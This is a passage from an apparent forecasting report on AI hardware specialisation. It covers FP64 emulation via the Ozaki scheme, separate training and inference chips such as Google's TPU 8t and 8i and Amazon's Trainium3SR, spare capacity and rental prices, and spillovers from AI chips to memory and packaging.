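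### Rebuilding FP64 results from small numbers

The main emulation method is the Ozaki scheme. The original version cuts each number into short slices and multiplies every slice of one number by every slice of the other. For example, 4,731 × 2,658 becomes four products of two-digit numbers: 47 × 26, 47 × 58, 31 × 26 and 31 × 58. The computer shifts each product to its proper place and adds them up. The number of multiplications rises with the square of the number of slices, so FP8, which needs at least 11 slices per number, requires at least 121 multiplications.

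Ozaki II, a version from 2025, works with remainders instead, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of divisors. Suppose a computer must calculate 1.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1.1 but can multiply only single-digit numbers.

1. **Scale.** Multiply every input by 10 to get whole numbers. The sum becomes 12 × 9 + 7 × 11.
2. **Take remainders.** Choose divisors that share no common factor, here 5, 7 and 9, and replace each number with its remainder.
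3. **Multiply and add.** Do the whole calculation once for each divisor, using only the remainders.

| Divisor | Remainders of 12 and 7 | Remainders of 9 and 11 | Sum of products | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 and 0 | 2 and 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 and 7 | 0 and 2 | 14 | 5 |

4. **Reconstruct.** Find the number that leaves remainders of 0, 3 and 5. The number 10 works for the divisors 5 and 7, and adding 35 changes neither remainder. Going up through 45, 80, 115 and 150, the first number that also leaves 5 when divided by 9 is 185.
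5. **Undo the scaling.** Both factors in each product were 10 times too large, so divide by 100. The answer is 1.85, which is exactly right.

The method works because only one whole number from 0 to 314 has those three remainders, 315 being 5 × 7 × 9. If the inputs can be negative, the product of the divisors $m_i$ must exceed twice the size of the largest possible result $C$:

$$m_1 m_2 \cdots m_r > 2\max|C|$$

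Real implementations scale by powers of two, which computers can undo exactly. Matsuoka uses 12 divisors. Each divisor needs three FP8 multiplications, and finding the largest values takes one more, so each FP64 multiplication requires 3 × 12 + 1 = 37 FP8 multiplications. Dividing the FP8 speeds in the table by 37 gives an FP64 ceiling of about 135 teraflops for the B300 and 473 for Rubin.

Scaling is the weak point of emulated FP64. If the inputs include both very large and very small numbers, a scale that suits the large ones cuts digits off the small ones. Keeping those digits takes more divisors and more time, so the speed depends on the data.

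### How much science could run this way

Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, published the first version of his paper in June 2026. He argues that native FP64 is no longer a hardware requirement for the main kinds of simulation that depend on matrices. His model finds which part of the work takes longest. In simplified form, the running time is

$$T = \max\left(\frac{37W}{P_{\text{FP8}}},\ \frac{Q}{B},\ \frac{c\,r\,n}{P_{\text{int}}}\right) + T_{\text{rebuild}}$$

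The first term is the time for the multiplications, where $W$ is the number of FP64 operations and $P_{\text{FP8}}$ is the FP8 speed. The second is the time to move $Q$ bytes through memory with bandwidth $B$. The third is the time to convert $n$ inputs into remainders for $r$ divisors, where each conversion takes $c$ instructions on integer circuits with speed $P_{\text{int}}$. $T_{\text{rebuild}}$ is the reconstruction time.

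The memory term matters because many simulations do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. A seven-point stencil, for example, updates each point of a three-dimensional grid from its own value and those of its six neighbours. That takes about half an operation per byte, so the B300's memory could support 4 teraflops, but its native FP64 circuits can do only 1.3. Emulation could close that gap if the conversion is fast enough.

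The next table shows Matsuoka's projected speeds on the B300 relative to native FP64. The last column uses the conversion overhead that NVIDIA engineers counted in the company's existing software.

| Calculation | With ideal conversion | With counted conversion cost |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix times eight vectors at once | 12 times | 4.8 times |
| Seven-point stencil | 3.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Mostly-zero matrix times one vector | 1.2 times | 0.48 times |

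Multiplying large, full matrices speeds up far more, by up to 104 times on the B300. The three-dimensional Fourier transform, which breaks data down into waves, would run 1.3 to 1.9 times faster than in native FP64, but still 4.9 to 6.7 times slower than the memory allows.

Early versions of the paper left out the conversion overhead. After the NVIDIA engineers Bayraktar, Gunnels and Caday pointed this out, Matsuoka assigned the mostly-zero matrices back to native FP64. He also keeps native FP64 as a fallback for data with too wide a range. All his results are modelled limits, and measurements are to follow in a later paper. The title *FP8 is All You Need* therefore overstates the paper's findings, which suggest that most of the FP64 circuitry could be removed but some should stay.

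NVIDIA's figure for emulated FP64 on Rubin is about 200 teraflops, or 42% of Matsuoka's theoretical ceiling. The shortfall could be the usual gap between theoretical and practical speed, or the result of conversion costs on medium-sized matrices. Matsuoka proposes testing a range of matrix sizes to find out. Because NVIDIA's figure covers only matrix multiplication, it should be compared with the H100's matrix figure of 67 teraflops rather than its non-matrix figure of 34. By that comparison, Rubin is about three times as fast, a much smaller gain than in FP8.

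AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, seems less convinced that emulation is sufficient. Matsuoka sees AMD's positioning of its MI430X chip as a sign of this doubt, and the exceptions he himself notes support it.

### Tests on scientific codes

NVIDIA added FP64 emulation to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, in October 2025. The library inspects the inputs, selects a precision that should match native FP64, and uses the native circuits when emulation wouldn't help. According to NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*, emulation didn't speed up operations on small matrices, but the materials-science program Quantum Espresso ran 1.5 times faster overall with automatic settings. With a lower precision set by hand, it ran nearly 3 times faster and the results still agreed to 12 significant digits.

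Independent tests are at an earlier stage. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*, a project description, cites speed-ups of up to 13.2 times for matrix multiplication but warns of "hidden" drawbacks that depend on the data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) emulated the matrix multiplications in a materials code at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) and a partner centre in Pittsburgh, without changing the code. Accuracy depended on the problem's mathematical properties as well as the precision, so they recommend adjusting the precision to the problem.

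TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) lists the new supercomputer's 4,000 Blackwell GPUs at 160 petaflops on FP64 circuits and about 288 petaflops, or 1.8 times as much, for matrix multiplication by the Ozaki method. If matrix multiplication takes up half of a program's running time, the whole program would run about 1.3 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

In the slides *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, Stanzione (2026) put Horizon at about 300 petaflops of double precision and asked whether emulation would add more. Adding the native GPU figure in the user guide to roughly 62 petaflops from the ordinary processors gives only about 222 petaflops. It isn't clear what accounts for the difference. Anyone using such totals as an indicator should check which hardware and operations they include.

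### Which way the evidence points

Scientists and AI developers still buy the same chips. NVIDIA's Rubin announcement names the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany, the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center and Los Alamos National Laboratory as customers. This is only weak support for the indicator that weakens 1A, because these centres also want to run AI, and they may accept mediocre FP64 since a chip designed only for simulation would have too few buyers. Thompson and Spanuth expected the slow lane to be a separate kind of processor, but it seems to be the FP64 part of a chip whose other parts keep getting faster.

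Emulation partly makes up for this, because it lets scientists use circuits that AI customers paid for. But it relies on whichever number format AI developers currently favour. NVIDIA's first release of FP64 emulation used tensor cores for *INT8*, or 8-bit whole numbers. The B200 performs 4,500 trillion INT8 operations a second, but the B300 performs only about 165 trillion, so scientists needed an FP8 version to use emulation on the newer chip.

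The indicator measures what chips can do, but the financial risk that makes 1A matter depends more on how many buyers there are outside AI. Even a chip that could do both jobs perfectly might not reduce that risk. If demand for AI collapsed, owners would need other customers for their accelerators, and scientific computing is a small market. Horizon, a flagship academic machine, has only 4,000 GPUs. A handful of such machines could not absorb the equipment that four technology companies plan to buy with most of this year's $725 billion in capital spending.

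The sign of the opposite indicator, the dominance of specialised hardware, is also doubtful. Specialised chips make AI investment riskier, but they also result from high demand. The threshold for a chip that is only twice as fast is 81,000 units, so AI demand would justify specialised designs under normal growth, and even more clearly under explosive growth. If, for illustration, a forecaster gives specialised dominance a probability of 0.80 under normal growth, 0.85 under limited transformation and 0.90 under explosive growth, observing it would move a starting forecast of 50%, 35% and 15% only to 48%, 36% and 16%. This change is small and in the opposite direction from the one the plus sign suggests.

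Comparing rental prices for the B200 and B300 would be more informative. The two chips come from the same family and have similar FP8 speeds, but only the B200 has strong native FP64. If rents for the B300 fell much faster than rents for the B200 during a slump in AI demand, that would show that other uses were supporting the B200's value. The test isn't perfect, because the B300 also has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, which should raise its price.

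A simpler test would be whether the specification of NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2028 lists at least 33 teraflops of native FP64. Forecasters should record emulated speeds separately, because otherwise a chip with almost no FP64 circuitry could appear to pass.

### New methods, new devices and unused gains

Three other indicators on Muireall's list also concern how tightly AI is tied to its present hardware.

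One indicator is **churn between AI paradigms**. Frequent changes of method would strengthen 1A if each change made existing chips less useful. So far, most new methods have suited the same hardware. *Defying Moore* finds that image recognition, speech recognition, recommendation and language models all rely on three broad types of operation. A forecaster should therefore count a new paradigm only if it runs badly on existing accelerators. Low churn can be misleading, because developers may never try methods at scale that don't suit the available chips. Number formats have changed faster than methods, as the cut in INT8 shows.

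**New devices that attach to ordinary silicon processes** could make hardware more adaptable. Neuromorphic devices, for example, store and process signals in the same place, somewhat as brain cells do. A chipmaker that could add them to standard wafers would not need a new kind of factory. *Defying Moore* puts the design of a new chip on an existing process at about 18 months, compared with the 10 to 12 years that Muireall gives for a new type of device. A laboratory prototype is therefore weak evidence about the next decade. A better sign would be a major manufacturer offering the device as a standard option and a customer selling a product that uses it. Even then, a device useful only for AI might make the chip more specialised.

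**Technical gains left unused because the whole system would have to change** would strengthen 1A, since they show that existing designs are hard to abandon. FP64 emulation is a mild example. Argonne's slides list three choices for scientific programs. Keeping the existing FP64 algorithms carries the least development risk but may leave performance unused, converting suitable parts to lower precision requires careful testing, and redesigning the algorithms requires expertise. cuBLAS avoids some of this work by making the change inside the library, so programs that already rely on matrix multiplication can benefit without a rewrite. Someone still had to check that Quantum Espresso's answers remained good enough at the faster setting, and programs that do little matrix multiplication would need a redesign to gain much.

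## Checking whether training and deployment use separate equipment

A company whose AI chips are useless for science can still limit its risk if it can move them between training and inference as demand changes. Muireall therefore counts separate equipment for the two jobs as a sign of both specialisation (1A) and lumpy capital projects (1B). The opposite indicator is spare hardware that owners can switch to AI as soon as that is profitable. Such hardware would weaken both drivers.

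### Operations per byte

As in scientific simulation, whether arithmetic speed or memory speed limits a chip depends on how much arithmetic it does on each byte it fetches. Training and text generation both consist mainly of multiplying matrices, but they differ greatly in how much arithmetic they do per byte.

Take one layer of a model, with 8,192 × 8,192 parameters of half a byte each. It processes *tokens*, which are short pieces of text. Each token enters the layer as 8,192 half-byte numbers and leaves as 8,192 two-byte numbers. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so if the chip processes $b$ tokens together, the number of operations per byte is

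$$I(b) = \frac{2 \times 8192^2 \times b}{0.5 \times 8192^2 + 2.5 \times 8192 \times b}$$

In training, the whole text is known in advance, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once. With 8,192 tokens, it does about 5,460 operations per byte. When a model writes an answer, each token depends on the one before, so for a single user the chip processes one token at a time and does only 4 operations per byte.

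Google's TPU 8t can do about 1,930 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so arithmetic is the limit in the training example. In the writing example, the arithmetic circuits would be busy only 0.2% of the time. Serving many users together helps, because the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for all of them, but the TPU 8t would need about 680 simultaneous users to keep its circuits busy. Larger groups also tend to get slower answers. The formula leaves out the *KV cache*, the model's working record of each conversation, which the chip must read separately for every user.

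One stage of inference resembles training, though. Before answering, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once (*prefill*), which takes a lot of arithmetic. Only the next stage, when it generates the answer token by token (*decode*), depends so heavily on memory speed.

Training also requires fast links between chips, because thousands of them work on one model and must combine their results after every step.

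### Google's TPU 8t and 8i

Google announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference in April 2026. The specifications below come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), except for the operations per byte, which are calculated from the rows above them.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (gigabytes) | 216 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 6,528 | 8,601 |
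| Peak 4-bit speed (petaflops) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Operations per byte read | about 1,930 | about 1,170 |
| On-chip memory, or SRAM (megabytes) | 128 | 384 |
| Largest pod (chips) | 9,600 | 1,152 |
| Network | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Longest path among 1,024 chips | 16 hops | 7 hops |

A *pod* is a group of chips with fast direct links. In the torus, each chip connects to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. With 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid, the farthest chip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away. The grid suits training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. Many current models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only a few of their parts, and those parts may be on any chip in the pod. Boardfly adds direct links between distant groups of chips to reduce the number of hops. Both systems have the same link bandwidth, 19.2 terabits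 per second per chip, according to XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8*.

In 2026, Google took the new step of designing one TPU for training and another for inference and launching them together. The first TPU was an inference card, and Google then roughly alternated between inference and training designs, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* overstated the change when it reported that Google was shipping two distinct designs for the first time in the programme's history, because Google had also released two versions of its fifth generation in 2023. Google's *TPU history report*, a sample document on a tutorial site and therefore a weaker source, lists pods of 256 chips for the v5e and 8,960 for the v5p, so Google built the v5p to work in much larger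 groups of directly linked chips.

The chips hadn't shipped to cloud customers either. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat promised general availability later in 2026, but in November Google's product page still listed both chips as "coming soon", as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

Google's performance figures don't show how much its new chips gain from specialisation, because they compare each one with an older chip it should beat anyway. According to SiliconANGLE's *Two new TPUs to power the next wave of AI training* (2026), Google puts the 8t at up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar of the older chip, Ironwood, and the 8i at about 1.8 times for inference. Comparing the 8t and the 8i on the same job would be more useful, and their specifications allow a rough guess at the result. The 8t has 25% more arithmetic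 speed, so it should be about 25% faster at training. The 8i has 32% more memory bandwidth, so it should be about 32% faster at inference, and its extra SRAM and shorter paths probably widen that lead.

### Amazon, Nvidia and chips for one stage of inference

Amazon's Trainium chips have been better at inference than at training, although their name suggests training and Amazon has an older line, Inferentia, for inference. Chen and Patel (2026) report in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic runs its public models on Trainium2 and Trainium3, while researchers long found the chips awkward for training. The obstacle was software, because researchers constantly try new model designs and need a wide range of functions to work, whereas a model in service changes slowly. Amazon now supports PyTorch, the software that most researchers use, much more fully. Its newest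 inference system consists of Trainium chips, and it is unclear how much Inferentia is still used.

That system splits inference between two types of chip. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026), the existing Trainium3 handles prefill and the new Trainium3SR handles decode. The new chip stores everything in SRAM and has no high-bandwidth memory. A full system has 512 gigabytes of SRAM and can read all of it about 80,000 times a second, while a TPU 8i can read all of its high-bandwidth memory only about 30 times a second. Amazon says its model Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with both chips.

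Such a system would probably be little use for training. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 512 gigabytes could hold a model of at most about 32 billion parameters during training. The decode chip is therefore much more clearly limited to one job than the TPU 8i.

Nvidia has done something similar. Interfax's *Amazon представила новый ИИ-чип и новую ИИ-модель* reports that Nvidia paid $17 billion to license technology from Groq, a maker of inference chips, and now offers a Groq-based system that works alongside its Vera Rubin machines. ServeTheHome says that the other large cloud companies design chips only for inference and buy general hardware for training, though Amazon is an obvious exception.

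| System | Job | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t and 8i | Training (8t), inference (8i) | "Coming soon" in November |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Both | In commercial use |
| Amazon Trainium3SR | Decode | Limited preview from 1 December |
| Amazon Trainium4 | Both | Due in the second half of 2027 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Both | Available from Amazon's cloud in December |
| Nvidia's Groq-based system | Inference | Announced, volume of shipments unclear |

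The hardware in wide use can mostly do both jobs, and the most specialised systems are new or not yet on general sale.

### How chips move between jobs

Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025) said in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were both trained and served on TPUs. Google's new pair of chips keeps some of this flexibility. Vahdat says that "both chips can run various workloads", and Google recommends the 8i for post-training as well as inference.

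Much of post-training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Making the attempts is inference. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Suppose, for illustration, that writing uses 5% of a chip's peak speed and training uses 40%. The time needed is then proportional to 2/0.05 = 40 for writing and 6/0.40 = 15 for training, so inference would take up 73% of the chip time in a training run. In that case, a developer could use inference chips for much of its training. Anthropic already generates these attempts on Trainium2 and Trainium3.

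In November 2026, Google also announced the TPU 8tx, an inference system for governments and regulated companies that uses the same silicon as the 8t. Google replaced the torus network with Boardfly and changed the ordinary processors that manage the chips. Kumari reports in *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips* that customers can also use it to fine-tune models and do reinforcement learning. Training and inference machines therefore differ partly in the wiring around the chip. A new chip takes years to design, Google explains in ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026), but a new system around an existing chip can follow much sooner. The 8tx is strong evidence that Google can redirect chips it has not yet installed, but weaker evidence that it can redirect pods already running, since somebody would have to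 rebuild them.

General GPUs are even easier to move between training and deployment. Amazon sells its new Vera Rubin servers for both jobs, and Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that they deliver 2.5 times the inference performance and nearly twice the training performance of the previous generation.

### Estimating how much capacity is stuck

Few AI chips are completely unable to change jobs, so a forecaster should measure how much capacity a change would waste. Let $s_i$ be the share of total capacity in chips of type $i$, and let $r_i$ be the work per dollar those chips do in the other job, as a fraction of what the best chip for that job achieves. The loss if every chip had to change jobs is

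$$L = \sum_i s_i\,(1 - r_i)$$

For a fleet made up equally of TPU 8t and 8i chips at equal prices, the specifications give $r$ = 0.76 for the 8t in decode and 0.80 for the 8i in training, a loss of 22%. The actual loss is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out SRAM, networks and the 8i's much smaller pods.

Amazon's fleet shows how little decode chips might matter at first. Its cloud division installs an AI chip every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year, and plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years. If both figures count chips the same way, Nvidia supplies about 1 million a year, and the other 1.25 million are presumably mostly Trainium. Even if a tenth of that 1.25 million were decode chips, they would make up less than 6% of installations.

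Published data don't settle whether training and deployment use separate equipment. Google hasn't said how many 8t and 8i chips it is making, and Reuters' *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow* notes that its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't report TPU revenue separately. In November, Tom's Hardware found no independent test of any eighth-generation TPU. Developers also rarely disclose how they divide chip time between training, reinforcement learning and serving users. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports that some of Google's nearly 100 TPU customers now keep the chips in their own data centres, so Google can't reassign every TPU itself.

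A fixed test could use InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, to check whether Google's leading training chip generates fewer than half as many tokens per dollar as its leading inference chip at the end of 2028. If so, separate equipment would be a real barrier.

### Why a split raises the stakes

Suppose a company knows it will need 100 units of computing, but training might take anywhere from 40 to 60 of them, with deployment taking the rest. If the same machines can do both, it can buy 100 units. If each job needs its own machines, it has to buy 60 units for training and 60 for deployment, or 120 in total, to be sure of having enough. It might accept this if specialised machines cost at least a sixth less per unit, but it would be buying more units and paying for two designs (+1B). Some of the machines would also be idle however the work was split (+1A).

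Google has to guess early how to divide production between training and inference chips. Vahdat says Google anticipated the growth of inference several years before the chips appeared. Google has reduced the risk by making both chips on the same family of manufacturing processes with the same type of memory, so it may be able to shift production from one to the other. It still has money at risk in finished machines. Reuters reports that Alphabet now pays for TPU systems before customers do, and that unsold systems appear in its inventory.

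But training and deployment could also use separate equipment simply because demand for deployment has grown large enough to make specialised designs worth paying for. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the September quarter of 2026, with a "meaningful" contribution from TPU sales. Rapid deployment would be at least as likely under explosive growth as under normal growth, so the earlier example probably set the chance of separate equipment under explosive growth too low, at 0.6. If that chance were 0.8, the same as under normal growth, seeing separate equipment would not change the odds between the two.

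### Spare hardware, rental prices and old GPUs

Muireall's opposite indicator is that developers train with as much computing as they can afford, and that more hardware is always available if AI becomes slightly more profitable. AI could then grow without waiting for the next large project.

The best measure would be how much existing hardware moves into AI when rents rise:

$$\text{response} = \frac{\%\ \text{change in AI hours from existing chips}}{\%\ \text{change in rent per hour}}$$

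If rents rose by 10% and owners of existing chips offered 2% more hours to AI users, the response would be 0.2, which suggests little spare hardware. The calculation must leave out newly made chips, because a factory expansion would otherwise look like spare hardware.

Rents alone are ambiguous. A fall could come from weak demand or from better new chips, and a rise could mean that the spare stock has run out. Listed hourly rents also miss much of the market. They would not include two deals that Tom's Hardware reported in April: Anthropic's commitment to 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, and Meta's multi-year rental agreement, which might cover 500,000 to 800,000 TPUs.

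The working life of old chips is a second indicator. Suppose a new GPU rents for $6 an hour and does four times the work of an old one. Customers should then pay up to $1.50 an hour for the old one, and its owner will keep it running as long as electricity and upkeep cost less than that. But if the data centre has no spare power, the old GPU uses power that a new one could use. Say the old GPU draws 0.7 kilowatts and the new one 1.4, and buying the new one costs $2.50 per hour of its life. The old GPU earns $2.14 an hour per kilowatt and the new one earns $2.50 after its purchase cost, so the owner would do better to replace the old GPU even though it still makes money. Early retirement can therefore be a sign of scarce power as well as of weak demand.

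Older chips seem to remain useful. Anthropic still serves paying customers on Trainium2, although Trainium3 is available. Tom's Hardware's report on SemiAnalysis's September tests implies that Nvidia's B200 generated about 30% more tokens per dollar than the newer B300 on one large model. That test used 8-bit arithmetic, so it didn't reflect the B300's advantage in 4-bit work.

These results weaken 1A a little, because an owner can keep earning from a chip after better ones appear. They don't show that a spare stock exists, since chips already running AI aren't available when demand rises. Vahdat describes power as a binding constraint in today's data centres, which suggests that developers can't get much more computing just by paying slightly more. For now, that counts against Muireall's indicator. The indicator would look stronger if rents rose and large numbers of GPUs moved into AI from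 graphics or simulation within a few months.

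## Checking whether advances pass between AI hardware and other semiconductors

Even if AI chips have few other uses, the AI boom could leave the chip industry with better factories and techniques for making other chips. A *spillover* is an advance or capacity funded for one use that lowers cost or raises performance in another. In two of Muireall's indicators, weak spillovers are a sign of specialisation (+1A). The first is that generic progress in semiconductors only marginally advances AI hardware, and the second is that advances in AI hardware are difficult to repurpose for the rest of the industry.

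### Four things that could be repurposed

Whether AI hardware is "repurposable" depends on what is being transferred. *Finished chips* are the hardest to repurpose. Scientists can use some accelerators, partly through FP64 emulation, but an accelerator's HBM sits in the same package as the processor, so nobody can move it to a laptop. *Production capacity* is easier to repurpose because a factory that makes HBM this year may be able to make PC memory next year. *Manufacturing knowledge*, such as a better way of joining chips together, can spread even if the equipment is never repurposed. *Designs and standards*, such as a number format or a connection between chips, can spread even to companies that own no factories.

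| What moves | Test | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Do owners rent at least 10% of accelerator hours to users outside AI? | Cloud companies' usage data, where they publish it |
| Production capacity | When HBM becomes less profitable than ordinary memory, does output of ordinary memory rise within a year? | Quarterly reports of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron |
| Manufacturing knowledge | Does a technique that first appeared in accelerators reach a mass-market product within five years? | Product specifications, and TSMC's quarterly revenue by process and type of customer |
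| Designs and standards | Do products outside AI combine chips from different companies through a public standard? | Standards bodies and product specifications |

### How much general progress contributes to AI chips

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, broke down the growth in the peak speed of Nvidia's leading chips. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, and his figures cover the 12 years from the K20X, at about 4 trillion operations a second, to the B200, at 20,000 trillion. Because the factors multiply, a fair way to compare them is by their logarithms. If source $i$ made chips $g_i$ times faster, its share of the gain is

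$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\ln g_i}{\sum_j \ln g_j}$$

| Source of the gain | Times faster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do many multiplications at once | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity, or skipping zeros | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chip area | 2 | 8% |

The factors multiply to 4,800, close to the 5,000-fold gain that Dally reports. The second row is large because simple instructions waste energy. Fetching the instruction and data for a single multiplication and addition took 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies small matrices reduced that overhead to about a fifth of the energy used for arithmetic.

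Only the manufacturing process is clearly generic progress. The extra chip area is partly generic too, since the B200 consists of two of the largest dies (single pieces of silicon) a chipmaker can produce, joined to work as one GPU. Counting both as generic gives 21%. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes an earlier version of the breakdown, in which the process contributed a factor of 2.5 to a 1,000-fold gain up to the H100. Comparing the two versions suggests that the gain from the H100 to the B200 came from a smaller number format (a factor of 2), more silicon (a factor of 2) and a better process (a factor of only 1.2).

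Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object to comparisons of this kind because they mix number formats. A 4-bit operation does less than a 32-bit one, and formats can't keep shrinking. They tracked 16-bit arithmetic instead, using 32-bit speeds for older chips that had no 16-bit circuits, and found that the best chips doubled in speed every 1.32 years. At that rate, chips would become about 550 times faster in 12 years. If a threefold gain came from the manufacturing process, its share of the total on a logarithmic scale would still be small, at 17%.

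But these shares probably understate what the manufacturing process contributed. Smaller transistors provided the room engineers needed for the matrix circuits, but Dally's breakdown counts the resulting gain only under the circuits.

It also leaves out memory speed, the main limit on decode, because it measures peak arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth on the best chips grew by 29.6% a year, or about 22-fold over 12 years, helped by Nvidia's adoption of HBM in 2016. Four-bit numbers also take up an eighth of the space of 32-bit numbers. A task limited only by memory would therefore have sped up by roughly 22 × 8 = 180 times, and bandwidth would account for 60% of that gain on a log scale. The indicator's reading therefore depends on the type of work, since generic progress has been a minor source of arithmetic speed, while memory makers have been essential to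 inference.

A threefold gain from the process over 12 years is about 10% a year. If designers run out of smaller number formats and better instructions, improvement in AI chips could slow to near that rate, unless packaging and memory make up the difference. That possibility is a good reason to repeat the calculation for each new generation, with the number format fixed at FP8 and sparsity excluded. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* lists the speed, die size and other specifications of more than 180 accelerators, which is enough for most of this work.

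### Gamers paid for the first AI chips

The GPU, AI's most important piece of hardware, began as a spillover from other kinds of computing. *On the Basis of Brain* (Prytkova and Vannuccini, 2020) traces the idea behind it to supercomputers of the 1970s, which applied one instruction to many numbers at once. Computer games created a mass market for that idea in the 1990s, because drawing a scene means repeating the same simple calculation across the screen.

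Nvidia released CUDA, software for running calculations other than graphics on its GPUs, in 2007, but it drew little enthusiasm. In 2009 Raina and colleagues showed that a GPU could train a neural network 12 to 72 times faster than an ordinary processor. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet classified images in a well-known competition with an error rate of 15.3%, and AI developers' demand for GPUs then grew rapidly. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017.

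The two product lines have since diverged. Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs use HBM, while its desktop GPUs still use GDDR, a cheaper graphics memory. Some benefits of AI hardware have also reached gamers, whose cards have had tensor cores since 2018 and use them to sharpen images.

This history suggests caution about the second indicator, because low reuse of AI hardware today is only weak evidence about reuse in ten years. A forecaster who checked in 2007 whether advances in gaming chips were useful for AI would have found almost nobody using them that way. However, researchers in 2009 could experiment on cheap consumer cards, while similar experiments with AI accelerators may have to wait until old ones are cheap. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the launch price of Nvidia's best data-centre GPU rose by 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, or about 40-fold.

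### Who else uses what AI pays for

**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) has few customers outside accelerators, mainly because of its price. In the second quarter of 2025, the current generation, HBM3e, cost more than four times as much as DDR5, the standard memory of new PCs and servers, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). The gap has since narrowed, but only because other memory has become much more expensive. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* quotes the research firm Counterpoint, which in October 2026 put memory in general at about $2 per gigabit, up from 20 to 30 cents in the past, with the newer HBM4 heading towards $4. At those prices, the 16 gigabytes in an ordinary laptop would cost about $256, compared with $26 to $38 a few years ago, and the same amount of HBM4 would cost $512.

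**Advanced packaging** joins several dies so closely that they behave almost like one chip. Nvidia sold boards with more than one GPU die as early as 2012, but a slow link connected them. In the B200, the link carries 10 terabytes a second. Smaller dies, or *chiplets*, are also cheaper to make, because a single defect ruins less silicon. AI companies did not invent this approach, and AMD has built ordinary desktop processors from chiplets since 2019, with a simpler and cheaper connection. The most elaborate packaging is still mostly for AI, and Deloitte describes the packaging, memory and computing chips in AI data centres as "fairly special-purpose". Packaging prices are rarely public, so a forecaster has to look for signs of adoption instead, such as the first mid-priced laptop with HBM beside its processor.

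**Leading-edge processes** have the widest use. Phone and PC makers buy chips from the same generations of factory as AI companies, although Nvidia's latest GPUs use versions of the process that TSMC tailored to them. AI may benefit other chips mainly by helping to pay for new processes. Kumar (2025) argues in *AI helped save the chip industry* that these processes cost billions of dollars to develop, that customers outside AI don't want to pay more for chips, and that AI demand has let the industry put off dealing with this problem. He also thinks the technologies in AI processors have little use elsewhere. If he is right on both points, phone makers benefit from AI spending without using any of the technology in AI processors, and a collapse in AI demand would slow improvements in their chips too. Kumar was writing an opinion column and assumed that AI progress was stalling, which now looks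 wrong, but his argument about who pays for new factories doesn't depend on that assumption. The argument would fail if TSMC's reports showed that phone makers still paid for most of the output of each new process in its first year.

### How the memory shortage spread

Memory is the best test of whether production capacity can move between AI hardware and other semiconductors, because memory makers have already been moving theirs. Almost all of this memory is *DRAM*, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers, and HBM is also made of DRAM chips. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had 90.5% of DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). These companies can start ordinary DRAM or HBM on the same production lines. For HBM, they then have to make holes for vertical wiring, stack the chips, connect them and test the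 whole stack.

HBM uses far more silicon for the same amount of memory. Micron has put the ratio for HBM3e at about three to one against DDR5, because the dies are larger and more of the finished stacks fail. If memory makers move a share $h$ of their wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, and HBM needs $r$ times the wafer area per bit, total output in bits becomes

$$B = (1-h) + \frac{h}{r}$$

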